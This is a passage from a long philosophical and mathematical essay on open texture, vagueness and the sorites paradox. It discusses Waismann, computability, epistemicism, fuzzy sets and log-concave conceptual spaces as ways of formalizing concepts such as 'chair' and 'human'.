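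The philosopher Simon Blackburn, quoted by Shapiro and Roberts, uses "mother" as an example of a word that has open texture without being vague. People used to take for granted that the woman who produces the egg also carries the child. Reproductive technology means that these can be two different women, and a third may bring the child up. In Spivak and Kent's olog, "has as mother" is an arrow, so each person must have exactly one mother. With egg donation and surrogacy, the arrow has several candidate values and no rule for choosing among them. The olog's author can repair this by using three arrows, for the genetic mother, the gestational mother and the mother who rears the child. But the arrow for the genetic mother needs repair too in cases of mitochondrial donation, where one woman's egg supplies the maternal half of the child's nuclear DNA and another woman's egg supplies the small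 amount of DNA in the mitochondria.

According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community faced with an unexpected case can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on several meanings, or coin new terms, as happened with "mother". Formal models of such sharpenings exist, but they apply only after somebody has described the case.

Shapiro and Roberts see no need to settle whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or vagueness a kind of open texture. For formalization, the practical difference between them is enough. A modeller who knows that backrests vary in height can draw a cutoff along that scale or assign a degree to each point on it, but can do neither for a scale that is missing from the model.

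### Objections

Ben-Yami objects that Waismann does not properly separate what words mean from what we can know. The cat example gives some grounds for this objection. Waismann asks whether he can be absolutely certain there is a cat next door, a question about evidence, and then asks what he should *say* if the cat grew enormous, a question about the word. Someone could know everything about the giant cat and still not know what to call it. Shapiro and Roberts therefore advise readers not to put much weight on the example's language of verification.

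According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can verify this by checking every even number, yet Waismann holds that "even", "sum" and "prime" are completely defined. So even on his own account, verification can be incomplete without open texture. The charge damages his argument against verificationism more than it damages his claim about concepts. That argument matters less now, since, as Margalit notes in *Open Texture*, nobody defends complete verificationism any more.

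Ben-Yami also objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions draw boundaries. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke later proposed another way to draw them. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples we call gold, and scientists discover what that nature is. If they are right, our use of the word had already settled whether the radiating metal was gold, even if nobody in 1945 knew the answer.

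Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this reply, but they argue that the reply covers only worlds divided up much as ours is, and that it is unclear what makes a word the name of a natural kind. How people classify things also depends on what they are doing. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, a biologist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. *Human* has the same problem. Biology might set its boundary as the name of a species, but most people who say "do not injure humans" are not deferring to biologists, and biology covers only creatures on this planet or ones with similar evolutionary histories. If the one-span man came from somewhere else, a biologist could truthfully say that he does not belong to our species, but we would still have to decide how to treat him.

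Ogleznev defends Waismann by making open texture a permanent feature of empirical concepts. He argues that we know in advance that no definition of such a concept will be final, and that strange events only reveal this. He takes seriously Waismann's remark that open texture is something like the possibility of vagueness, and compares it to the possibility of error, which is not a kind of error. This view explains why repairing a definition never makes it final, but it goes further than the evidence. Waismann himself said "most" empirical concepts and supported the claim with a handful of imagined cases. These cases show that particular words have gaps and make it likely that similar words do, but they cannot show that every possible improvement to a definition would leave a gap.

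Shapiro and Roberts think that people who study meaning mostly should not care about cases like the giant cat. They distinguish *clarity* from *precision*. A word is precise if it has a definite extension in every conceivable situation, and very few words outside rigorous mathematics do. A word is clear if it is well enough defined in the situations in which people actually use it, and if they can tell which reading the speaker intends. Communication needs only clarity, and bizarre thought experiments do not count against a word's clarity.

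This reply is a good one for ordinary speakers, who can stop and decide when something strange turns up, but a written definition that has to work without them cannot do that. Some strange cases have also become real, such as a child with two biological mothers, which for most of history was as much a fantasy as a giant cat.

### A concept that was formalized successfully

Open texture does not rule out formalization. Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were closed, and said that the description of a triangle is complete once someone has given its three sides. Shapiro replies that many of these concepts were open for a long time before mathematicians closed them with definitions.

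One of Shapiro's examples is *polyhedron*. Euclid proved theorems about these solids without a definition that decided every case. Leonhard Euler later noticed that the numbers of vertices, edges and faces seemed always to satisfy $V - E + F = 2$. For a cube, $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Some mathematicians refused to call such solids polyhedra, while others accepted them and looked for a more general theorem. Shapiro holds that earlier use of the word had not settled who was right, and that people learned a good deal about geometry from both approaches.

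*Computable* is a better test because its formal definition has been so successful. In the early 1930s, a computable function was roughly one whose values a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Today the standard definition uses *Turing machines*, idealized devices that follow a finite table of instructions and never run out of time or storage. The Church–Turing thesis is that a function on the natural numbers is computable exactly when some Turing machine computes it.

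Shapiro argues that the older use left at least two matters open. One was feasibility. The Ackermann function has a simple recipe, but its values grow so fast that computing it even for the pair (5, 5) would take more particles than the universe contains. Some mathematicians and logicians objected to the thesis on this ground. The other matter was what to say about partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. Consider

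$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the } n\text{th Turing machine halts on input } n,\\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

By the modern definition, $f$ is computable: run the $n$th machine on $n$ and write down 1 if it stops. If it never stops, nothing is written, which is allowed because $f$ has no value there. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley, whom Shapiro discusses, insist that a proper algorithm must also register when there is no value. An algorithm that did this for $f$ would determine whether each machine halts on its own number, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether $f$ is computable, and Shapiro maintains that nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s settled which was right.

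The modern choice to include partial functions won because it was fruitful. It lets a procedure list all computable functions by listing the Turing machines, and much of computability theory depends on that list. No procedure can list exactly the computable functions that have a value for every input. Suppose one could, and call the functions $f_0, f_1, f_2, \dots$. Then $d(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would also be computable and have a value for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list. When the list includes partial functions, $d$ is on it, say as $f_k$, and the equation $f_k(k) = f_k(k) + 1$ shows only that $f_k$ has no value at $k$.

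On the opposing view, the concept of computability was determinate from the start, and Turing was the first to see it clearly. Shapiro finds a similar view about sets in Kurt Gödel and George Boolos, who thought the modern axioms describe a single coherent notion of set that was there all along. The best argument for this view of computability is convergence. Alonzo Church's definition, Turing's and one based on recursive equations look quite different, but they turned out to pick out the same functions. If people had simply been making choices, we would expect at least some of them to have chosen differently.

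The convergence is hard to explain away for functions that have a value everywhere, if we agree to ignore limits of time and storage. Shapiro's two examples concern whether to ignore those limits and what to do with functions that lack some values. Each side may therefore be right about a different part of the concept. Following Waismann, Shapiro doubts that there is always a sharp fact about whether an older concept is the same as its modern successor.

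On either account, *computable* had advantages that *human* lacks. It applied to functions on the natural numbers, and once someone has specified such a function, its properties cannot change, whereas a physical substance might start giving off radiation. New kinds of function did surprise mathematicians, but no experiment could produce one outside that domain. The candidates for *human* depend on what biology and technology bring about. Attempts to define the word have also not converged. Definitions by ancestry, bodily form and capacity for reason agree on the people we meet every day but disagree on embryos and the one-span man.

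Mathematicians could also set feasibility aside, because those who cared about it could study it separately, as complexity theory, and leaving a function out did it no harm. Shapiro says that anyone who replaces an intuitive notion should state what the replacement is for and show that it does that job. Turing's definition does its job very well, since it lets people prove that no procedure can solve certain problems. In an instruction to protect humans, the word "humans" has to pick out everyone the agent ought to protect. To check whether a definition did that, we would have to rely on the judgments it was supposed to replace.

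## Why a sharp classification cannot preserve similarity

A sharp classification causes problems even when nothing unforeseen happens. Take a dining chair, $x_0$, whose seat is a flat board, with a backrest 50 centimetres high and legs 40 centimetres long. A carpenter makes 100 more objects, $x_1$ to $x_{100}$, each with a backrest 5 millimetres lower and legs 4 millimetres shorter than the one before, so $x_{100}$ is just the board. Everyone would call $x_0$ a chair and nobody would call $x_{100}$ one, but it seems absurd that a few millimetres of wood could determine whether something is a chair.

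*Tolerance*, a term the philosopher Crispin Wright introduced in the 1970s, is the principle that a very small difference never changes whether a concept applies. If "chair" is tolerant, then $x_1$ is a chair because $x_0$ is, $x_2$ is a chair because $x_1$ is, and after 100 such steps the board is a chair. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that the reasoning also works backwards, from the board to the conclusion that the dining chair is not a chair. Since the series starts with a chair and ends with something else, some object in it must be the last chair, so competent speakers seem to have to draw a line that tolerance rules out.

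### Composing resemblances

Suppose a modeller draws an arrow labelled "resembles" between any two objects at most one step apart. Every object resembles itself, which supplies the identity arrows. But arrows in a category must compose, so the arrows from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and from $x_1$ to $x_2$ require an arrow from $x_0$ to $x_2$, even though these objects are two steps apart. Repeating this gives an arrow from $x_0$ to $x_{100}$, so the dining chair resembles the board. Since neighbours resemble each other in both directions, every object has an arrow to every other, and the order of the series is lost.

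Everyday resemblance is not transitive, so the modeller could give the composites a different meaning. The arrow from $x_0$ to $x_{100}$ might mean "can be turned into, by 100 small changes". That is true of the chair and the board, but it doesn't help classify them. Let the possible answers form a category with two objects, "yes" and "no", and only their identity arrows. A functor into this category sends every arrow to an identity, so the two ends of an arrow always get the same answer.

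"Looks the same as" may be transitive, even though "at most one step apart" is not. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021), a work on the mathematics of perceived differences, sets out conditions on perceptual matching under which nobody can construct a sorites series. One condition is that every stimulus shown in one of two places has a match in the other. Whether human vision meets these conditions is an empirical question. The carpenter's series does not depend on the answer, because "at most one step apart" is a matter of measurement, and items two steps apart fail that test even though each is one step from the item between them.

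*Tolerance and the distributed sorites* discusses a proposal to accept tolerance in each single case but ban repeated appeals to it. For example, one may assume that removing a little wood does not change an object's classification, but may not apply that assumption repeatedly. In categorical terms, this keeps the arrows but drops their composition, which leaves a graph. But a sharp classification still cannot preserve similarity, because the proof does not require resemblances to compose.

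### The proof

A *reflexive graph* is a set of points, some joined by edges, in which every point has a loop joining it to itself. In the graph of objects, the points are the 101 objects, and an edge joins each object to each of its immediate neighbours. The graph of answers has two points, "yes" and "no", with a loop on each and no edge between them. A map $f$ from objects to answers preserves similarity if it sends any two objects joined by an edge to answers joined by an edge.

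Now take two neighbours, $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. Their answers must be joined by an edge, and since the only edges among the answers are loops, the answers must be the same. Therefore

$$f(x_0) = f(x_1) = \dots = f(x_{100}).$$

The map classifies either everything as a chair or nothing as a chair. This holds even if resemblance is not transitive, because equality between the map's outputs is transitive.

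Adding an edge between "yes" and "no" removes the obstacle, but it also makes the requirement to preserve similarity trivial. Every function from objects to answers then preserves edges, even one that alternates between yes and no all the way down the series.

*A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites* (Dzhafarov, 2016) presents a much more general version. Each object $x$ has one or more *vicinities*, which are sets containing $x$ and the things close to it in some sense. Two objects $a$ and $b$ are connected if every way of choosing one vicinity per object yields a finite chain of overlapping vicinities from $a$ to $b$. A function $\pi$ gives each object its answer. If $a$ and $b$ are connected and $\pi(a) \neq \pi(b)$, then some object has no vicinity on which $\pi$ is constant.

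To prove the theorem, suppose every object has a vicinity on which the answer is constant. Choose such a vicinity for each object and follow the chain from $a$ to $b$. Overlapping vicinities share an object and therefore an answer, so the answer at $a$ must equal the answer at $b$. In the carpenter's series, the vicinity of an object consists of the object and its neighbours. The theorem does not require a measure of distance, or even that closeness be symmetric.

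In *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015) identify three assumptions behind the sorites paradox that cannot all be true: each object has a definite answer, close objects get the same answer, and a chain of close objects links two that get different answers. They add that the second assumption, tolerance, could not even be formulated without the first, because the same pile of sand might then be a heap on one occasion and not on another, even though nothing is closer to a pile of sand than itself.

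### The continuous version

The carpenter could also plane the chair down continuously, so that $t$ takes every value from 0 for the dining chair to 100 for the board. The interval $[0,100]$ is *connected*, meaning that one cannot split it into two disjoint nonempty open sets. In the discrete topology on the two answers, "yes" and "no" are each open sets, so if $f$ is continuous, $f^{-1}(\text{yes})$ and $f^{-1}(\text{no})$ are both open. These sets are disjoint and cover the interval, so one of them must be empty, and $f$ is again constant.

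*A Topological Sorites* (Weber and Colyvan, 2010) builds a version of the paradox on this fact. It treats tolerance as local constancy, meaning that each point has a neighbourhood throughout which the answer stays the same. A vague concept is then one that is locally constant but not constant across the whole space. No such concept exists in a connected space, so *Deconstructing a topological sorites* (Rizza, 2013) suggests that the argument might instead support the claim that no sorites can arise there. Mahoozi's doctoral thesis turns this into a dilemma. In a connected space, a tolerant concept applies to everything or to nothing, so it is not vague by this definition. In a disconnected space, a tolerant concept can have a boundary, but the sorites reasoning cannot cross the gap.

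This is a fair objection to the argument as a definition of vagueness, but it doesn't matter to someone formalizing "chair", who needs to know that the combination is empty. The choice of topology is a bigger problem, because someone has to decide what counts as close before any of these results apply. With the usual topology of a set of points at fixed distances, the 101 separate objects form a discrete space, and every classification of them is continuous. The continuous theorem therefore does not constrain the finite series, which needs the graph version. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov show that even in an interval, no two distinct points are connected if the vicinities of a point extend only to its right, so a tolerant classification can have a boundary.

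### What a sharp cut breaks

A sharp classification of the series can simply count $x_0$ to $x_{60}$ as chairs and the rest as not chairs. This is a valid function between sets, and any database can store it. It breaks only one of the 100 edges, the one between $x_{60}$ and $x_{61}$. So the claim that sharp maps distort vague concepts has an exact but modest form. If similarity is part of the structure, and a chain of similar cases links a clear yes to a clear no, then no map that gives those two cases different answers preserves the structure.

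Whether one broken edge matters depends on the concept. *Odd number* breaks every edge between consecutive whole numbers, and nobody considers that a defect. For *chair*, the break is a problem because nothing about $x_{60}$ seems to justify putting it there.

A modeller can simply choose a cutoff. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov regard arbitrariness as the main feature of such choices and argue that it causes no problem for classical logic. An arbitrary cutoff would probably also suit a furniture dealer who needs one for an invoice, but the dealer would be making a rule for invoices rather than finding out where "chair" stops applying.

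### A boundary that nobody can find

*Epistemicism* is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries but we cannot know where they are. Timothy Williamson is its best-known defender. On this view, one object in the series is the last chair, so the paradox's tolerance premise is false and classical logic needs no revision.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, says that an epistemicist owes two explanations: why we should believe in these boundaries, and why we cannot locate them. Williamson's best argument addresses our failure to locate them. Knowledge has to leave a margin for error. If I call $x_i$ a chair and the very next object is not one, I was right by luck, and a lucky guess is not knowledge. Write $C(x)$ for "$x$ is a chair" and $K(x)$ for "someone knows that $x$ is a chair". Then

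$$K(x_i) \Rightarrow C(x_{i+1}).$$

Let $x_k$ be the last chair. Since $x_{k+1}$ is not a chair, nobody knows that $x_k$ is one, so nobody can know that it is the last. The principle also does not restart the sorites, because $K(x_i)$ implies that $x_{i+1}$ is a chair but not that anyone knows it, and we therefore cannot apply the principle again.

This explains why a real boundary could stay hidden, but it does not show that there is one. Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, denies that it even explains our ignorance and argues that it relies on a crucial assumption Williamson has not justified. But Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, points out that we may find sharp boundaries implausible merely because we assume that we could discover them. If so, the implausibility should count for less.

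The main objection is that it is unclear what could fix the boundary. Williamson answers that meaning depends on use, so speakers' dispositions to apply "chair" determine its exact extension. Some function would then have to map those dispositions, including all the wavering that McCloskey and Glucksberg recorded, to a boundary at $x_{60}$ instead of $x_{59}$. Diana Raffman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that this function must be unknowable, like the boundary itself, because we could recognize the right one only by checking that it gave the right boundaries. John Burgess has raised a similar objection about what determines content, and Weatherson considers his arguments largely correct.

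Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov object that a consistent boundary would be easy to find. Suppose someone gives each object in the series a fixed answer and never says "chair" again after switching to "not a chair". We can then find the switch among its 100 possible positions with at most seven questions, by asking about the middle object of the remaining range each time. This objection to Williamson is weaker than it looks, because his boundary belongs to the shared word, and any one speaker may switch in the wrong place. An epistemicist can accept that we could find everybody's personal cutoff and still not know the real one.

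For a modeller, epistemicism is an odd sort of comfort. The correct map to "yes" and "no" exists, but nobody can write it down, and it breaks an edge like any other sharp map. (Supervaluationists, by contrast, treat the different places to cut as admissible sharpenings, none of which is the correct one.)

### When only "yes" is confirmable

A modeller who wants a continuous map can change the topology on the answers. In the *Sierpiński space*, which also has two points, "yes" by itself is an open set but "no" by itself is not. A map into it is continuous as long as the set of cases that get "yes" is open. Return to the continuous series and let

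$$f(t) = \begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } t < 60,\\ \text{no} & \text{if } t \ge 60.\end{cases}$$

The set of yes cases is $[0,60)$, which is open in $[0,100]$, so $f$ is continuous without being constant.

One can read an open set as a property that a precise enough measurement would confirm. If $t = 59.9$, a ruler accurate to within 0.05 of a step can confirm "yes". If $t$ is exactly 60, no ruler with a margin of error, however small, can show which side of the line the object is on.

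Tolerance still holds for the yes cases if the margin can vary from case to case. In Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, a character called Alex makes this reply to Eubulides in an argument about which numbers are close to 1. In the chair example, a sequence can start at $t = 0$ and move half the remaining distance to 60 at each step, through 30, 45, 52.5 and so on. Every object in the sequence is a chair, every step is within the margin for its starting point, and the sequence never reaches 60.

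But the carpenter's 100 steps are all the same size. If a set of yes cases contains $x_0$ and the neighbours of each of its members, it contains the whole series. The Sierpiński space therefore avoids this result only when the steps can shrink without limit, which the original series does not allow.

It also leaves no room for a range of borderline cases. The cases we can confirm as chairs are $[0,60)$, those we can confirm as not chairs are $(60,100]$, and only the single point 60 is left over. A modeller could add a third answer, "unsettled", and keep "yes" and "no" as open sets. The map would still be continuous if, for example, "yes" were confirmed below 40 and "no" above 70, with everything in between unsettled. This looks more like a vague concept, but it has two sharp boundaries instead of one. Philosophers call the vagueness of "borderline" itself *higher-order vagueness*, and it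 is a standard objection to such three-way divisions. Hampton and Aina's finding that people are no steadier about "definitely" than about a plain "yes" supports this objection.

### Letting the answer change gradually

The remaining option is to require similar answers for similar cases instead of identical ones. Let the answer be a graded membership from 0 to 1. A map $f$ is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if

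$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\, d(x,y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$, where $d$ is the distance between them. So $L$ is a limit on how steeply the answer can change.

Measure distance in steps, and require $f(x_0) = 1$ and $f(x_{100}) = 0$. The total change cannot exceed the sum of the changes along the way, so

$$1 = |f(x_0) - f(x_{100})| \le \sum_{i=0}^{99} |f(x_i) - f(x_{i+1})| \le 100L,$$

and $L$ must be at least 0.01. Only one map achieves this, $f(x_i) = 1 - i/100$, which loses a hundredth at every step. A sharp cut needs $L = 1$, a hundred times as much.

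The flattest map has a drawback: it already makes $x_1$ slightly less than a chair. If the first 21 objects should all get 1 and the last 21 should all get 0, the whole change has to happen between $x_{20}$ and $x_{80}$, and the smallest possible slope rises to $1/60$, or about 0.017. The slope has to be steeper still if more objects are to get exactly 1 or 0.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov reach a similar map by supposing instead that an object determines the probability of each answer, which fits people who answer differently on different days. Hampton's curve relating typicality to the proportion of yes answers is a map of this kind. Its steepest slope is $0.57/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.23 per point of typicality, so a tenth of a point changes the predicted proportion by at most about two percentage points. Strict tolerance still fails, because the probability changes between neighbours, but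 the difference between a chair and a board can be spread over many steps.

A limit on the slope is useful only if the distance measures the relevant similarities. If $d$ measures appearance alone, a whale and a large shark must get similar answers to "Is it a fish?", so the modeller would have to include ancestry in the distance to separate them.

Gradual answers also have to guide actions, which are often not gradual. A dealer either loads $x_{51}$ onto the truck marked "chairs" or leaves it behind. If the dealer loads every object that scores at least 0.5, then with the flattest map he loads $x_{50}$ and leaves $x_{51}$, so the classification is sharp again. The dealer could instead load each object with a probability equal to its score. Neighbours would then have nearly the same chance of being loaded, but the dealer might load an object on Monday and leave the same object behind on Tuesday.

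## Fuzzy sets and convex regions: giving each case a degree

The map that falls by a hundredth at each step from the dining chair to the board is a *fuzzy set*. Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, introduced the idea in 1965. A fuzzy set on a collection $X$ of cases is a function

$$\mu : X \to [0,1]$$

that gives each case $x$ a degree of membership. An ordinary set is the special case in which every degree is 0 or 1. The cases with degree 1 form the *core* of the fuzzy set, and those with degree at least $t$ form its *$t$-cut*.

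Zadeh wanted to calculate with words. To model "very", for example, he squared the degree, so someone who is tall to degree 0.5 is very tall to degree 0.25. Lewis and Lawry (2014) report in *A Label Semantics Approach to Linguistic Hedges* that critics complain that squaring does not change a degree of 1, so a database search for "very tall" still returns everyone who is fully tall. Zadeh thought this was correct, since "very square" means the same as "square". Other critics call the operation arbitrary because it has roughly the right effect but nothing explains why the exponent should be 2.

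Giving each case a single number also ranks any two cases against each other, even when the comparison makes no sense. In 1967 Joseph Goguen, a student of Zadeh's, replaced the interval $[0,1]$ with other ordered scales $L$. For example, $L$ could consist of pairs of numbers, one for competition and one for physical effort, with one pair higher than another only if it is at least as high in both places. As a sport, chess might get $(0.9, 0.1)$, hiking $(0.1, 0.8)$ and tennis $(0.9, 0.8)$. Tennis is then more of a sport than either chess or hiking, which are not comparable with each other. This scale keeps separate the two criteria that Verheyen and colleagues found among their students, but anyone who needs a yes or a no must still decide how to weigh the two numbers.

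### Arrows between fuzzy sets

Goguen also organized these sets into a category. An object is a set $X$ together with a function $\mu: X \to L$. An arrow from $(X,\mu)$ to $(Y,\nu)$ is an ordinary function $f: X \to Y$ such that

$$\mu(x) \le \nu(f(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

Following an arrow can raise a thing's degree or leave it the same, but cannot lower it. Arrows compose because $\le$ is transitive.

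An arrow between fuzzy sets still either exists or does not. In the chair olog, if a tree stump is a chair to degree 0.3 and its sawn top is a seat to degree 0.4, the stump satisfies the condition for the arrow "has as seat". If the modeller later lowers the top's degree to 0.29, the arrow no longer exists, even if every other chair satisfies the condition.

Headlights also still count as furniture, because the links from headlight to lamp and from lamp to furniture still compose if they satisfy this condition. A modeller who wants the connection to weaken along the chain would have to give degrees to the arrows as well, as in enriched categories.

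### Striped apples and other combinations

In Zadeh's original rules, "not" subtracts the degree from 1, "or" takes the larger of two degrees and "and" takes the smaller. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith criticized these rules in a 1981 article that helped persuade many psychologists to abandon fuzzy logic. Their best-known example is a picture of an apple covered in stripes, which is a poor example of an apple but an excellent example of a striped apple. The rule for "and" doesn't allow this, because it never gives "striped apple" a higher degree than "apple". They also considered "an apple that is not an apple". Nothing should fit that description, but something that is an apple to degree 0.5 fits it to degree $\min(0.5, 1-0.5) = 0.5$.

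The striped apple is a problem for the minimum rule only if the degrees measure typicality. A striped apple is atypical but still fully an apple, just as a penguin is fully a bird. Its degrees of membership in "apple" and "striped thing" are therefore both 1, and so is their minimum.

That defence does not help with Hampton's experiments from the 1980s, which asked about membership. He found that people often accept something as "an A which is a B" more readily than they accept it as a B. Someone may deny that chess is a sport and still agree that it is a game which is a sport. In *Conceptual Combinations and Fuzzy Logic*, his chapter for Belohlavek and Klir's *Concepts and Fuzzy Logic* (2011), Hampton discusses this *overextension* together with compensation, in which a strong fit with one concept makes up for a weak fit with the other. He concludes that a theory of combination has to work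 with concepts' features. On this view, people accept chess as a game which is a sport because it has so many of the features of a game.

Belohlávek, Klir and colleagues (2009), in *Concepts and fuzzy sets*, replied that Osherson and Smith had mistaken one set of rules for the whole of fuzzy logic, which is not tied to the minimum. They are right that it offers many rules for "and". The standard ones are called *t-norms*. A t-norm $T$ is commutative and associative, never falls when one of its inputs rises, and satisfies $T(a,1) = a$, so that adding a condition which is fully met changes nothing. It follows that

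$$T(a,b) \le T(a,1) = a,$$

and by symmetry $T(a,b) \le b$. With inputs 0.4 and 0.9, the minimum gives 0.4, multiplication gives 0.36, and another common t-norm, $\max(0, a+b-1)$, gives 0.3. The minimum is in fact the largest t-norm, so replacing it with another one only makes overextension harder to explain.

Fuzzy logic also includes averages, which can exceed the smaller input. For example, the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.9 is 0.6. But averages are not associative. Given degrees of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, combining the first two and then the third gives about 0.73, while combining the last two and then the first gives 0.6. The degree to which something is "a cheap wooden chair" would then depend on which concepts are combined first, which is hard to accept for a category theorist who wants combination to behave like composition.

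One of Osherson and Smith's problems arises for any rule that calculates the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its parts alone. Suppose a half-planed chair counts as "a chair" to degree 0.5, and therefore as "not a chair" to degree 0.5. "A chair and a chair" should get 0.5, because it means the same as "a chair". "A chair and not a chair" should get 0, or at least something different. But the rule has to give both phrases the same degree, since the inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 each time. The 0 is debatable, because some people are willing to call a man of middling height both tall and not tall, but the two phrases still differ in meaning.

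Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, blame fuzzy set theory itself for many of these problems and prefer to work with the admissible sharpenings of a concept. No sharpening makes anything both an apple and not an apple, so the contradiction gets degree 0. But any sharpening that makes something a striped apple also makes it an apple, so its degree as a striped apple still cannot exceed its degree as an apple. If the degrees measure typicality, this limit conflicts with what people say about the picture.

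### Degrees from distances

Zadeh's definition does not specify where the degrees come from. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors derives concepts from geometry. His *conceptual spaces* have *quality dimensions* along which people compare things, such as weight, height, hue and brightness. Dimensions form a *domain* if a thing cannot have a value on one without having a value on the others. Hue and brightness share a domain because a colour with a hue must also have a brightness, whereas one can give a thing's height without mentioning its hue. Distance within a domain is straight-line distance, and the distances in separate domains are added.

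According to Gärdenfors, a natural property such as *red* is a *convex* region of a domain, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. He supports this with evidence about how people divide up colours and with the argument that convex regions are easier to learn. Lewis and Lawry point out that this view also fits prototype theory, because the centre of a convex region lies inside the region and can serve as the prototype. In a ring-shaped region, the centre would not be an example of the concept. Earlier experiments had predicted people's degrees of membership well for simple concepts, but it was still an open question whether such predictions would also work for combinations when Douven (2021), in *Fuzzy concept combination*, began to test the better-known fuzzy rules for "and".

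Bolt, Coecke and colleagues (2017), in *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I*, made conceptual spaces into a category. An object is a *convex algebra*, a set whose points can be mixed in any proportions. An arrow is a *convex relation*. This is a relation $R$ such that whenever $R(a,b)$ and $R(a',b')$ hold, so does

$$R\big(pa + (1-p)a',\; pb + (1-p)b'\big)$$

for every $p$ between 0 and 1. In words, mixing two related pairs gives another related pair. These relations compose, and they have enough structure for a functor to translate the grammar of a phrase into instructions for combining the meanings of its words.

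In a toy space of food and drink, a noun is a convex region that specifies ranges of colour, taste and texture. A banana, for instance, has a texture between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 (liquid) to 1 (solid). An adjective is a relation from the space to itself. "Yellow" relates each yellow point to itself and every other point to nothing, so applying it to "banana" leaves only the yellow bananas.

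A relation can also give results outside the noun's region, which an intersection of two sets cannot do. Suppose that the seats of chairs are between 40 and 50 centimetres high, and let "doll's" be the convex relation that pairs each object with one 7.5 times smaller. Applied to "chair", it gives seat heights from about 5.3 to 6.7 centimetres, a range that includes the doll's chair from the olog but no ordinary chair.

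Bolt and colleagues also try to capture how context moves a boundary. They count a banana as soft if its texture is at most 0.35, and an apple if its texture is at most 0.6. However, their relation for "soft" is not convex. Their definitions allow a soft banana with texture 0.3 and a soft apple with texture 0.55 to match in colour and taste. The point halfway between them has texture 0.425, which is too firm for a soft banana and below the 0.5 minimum for apples. Adding the missing points would restore convexity, but this point is a banana by their definition, so some firm bananas would become soft. Bolt and colleagues say that the definition works if the kinds of object are sufficiently distinct, but moving two kinds further apart only widens the gap between them.

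### Log-concave concepts

The regions in this category are sharp, so every point is in or out. Tull (2021), in *A Categorical Semantics of Fuzzy Concepts in Conceptual Spaces*, replaces each region with a function $C$ from the space to $[0,1]$. Gärdenfors's idea of betweenness suggests requiring

$$C\big(px + (1-p)y\big) \ge \min\{C(x), C(y)\},$$

so that a thing between two others belongs to the concept at least as much as the lesser of them. Functions with this property are *quasi-concave*. Equivalently, all their $t$-cuts are convex.

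Tull found that quasi-concavity does not survive multiplication. Let $C(x) = 1 - x/2$ and $D(y) = (y^2+1)/2$ for $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. Both are quasi-concave, and their product is 0.5 at $(0,0)$ and at $(1,1)$. Halfway between, it is $0.75 \times 0.625 \approx 0.469$, which is too low. He therefore uses a stricter condition. A function is *log-concave* if

$$C\big(px + (1-p)y\big) \ge C(x)^p\, C(y)^{1-p}.$$

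The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the two degrees, which is never less than their minimum. If two functions satisfy this inequality, their product does too, since the two inequalities can be multiplied together.

Here is a "chair" with two dimensions, seat height $h$ and backrest height $b$, both in centimetres. For each dimension, choose a range of ideal values and let the degree fall along a bell curve outside that range, as Tull suggests. Write $d(h, [40,50])$ for the distance from $h$ to the nearest height between 40 and 50, and let

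$$C(h,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(h,[40,50])^2}{2\cdot 10^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(b,[30,60])^2}{2\cdot 20^2}\right).$$

The spreads of 10 and 20 centimetres are guesses. If we ignore the thickness of the seat, the carpenter's series fits into the same space.

| Object | Seat height | Backrest height | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen chair | 45 | 50 | 1 |
| $x_{20}$ in the carpenter's series | 32 | 40 | 0.73 |
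| $x_{30}$ | 28 | 35 | 0.49 |
| Tree stump | 40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| $x_{50}$ | 20 | 25 | 0.13 |
| Doll's chair | 6 | 7 | 0.002 |
| $x_{100}$, the board | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Halfway between the stump and the kitchen chair, the seat is 42.5 centimetres high and the backrest 25. The degree there is 0.97, well above the $\sqrt{0.32 \times 1} \approx 0.57$ that log-concavity requires. The degrees of neighbours in the carpenter's series never differ by more than 0.025, so the function also meets the earlier requirement that similar things get similar answers.

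Tull describes the region with degree 1 as prototypical. This works badly for birds, because a penguin is fully a bird and would therefore count as a prototypical one. A modeller who wants to separate membership from typicality would need a second function.

Tull combines two concepts on the same space by multiplying their degrees. This rule is a t-norm, so it cannot produce overextension, and he leaves combinations such as "pet fish" for future work. The rule also turns "a chair and a chair" into the square of "chair", which was Zadeh's formula for "very".

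### What the maximality theorems prove

Tull justifies his choice of log-concave functions by showing that the measurable ones form the largest selection of permitted concepts on convex spaces that meets three conditions. First, every permitted concept is quasi-concave. Second, the product of a permitted concept on one space and a permitted concept on another is a permitted concept on the product space. Third, the permitted concepts on $[0,1]$ include either all straight-line functions or all functions $s \mapsto \lambda^{-s}$ with $\lambda \ge 1$. Any selection that meets these conditions contains only log-concave functions, and the set of all measurable log-concave functions also meets them.

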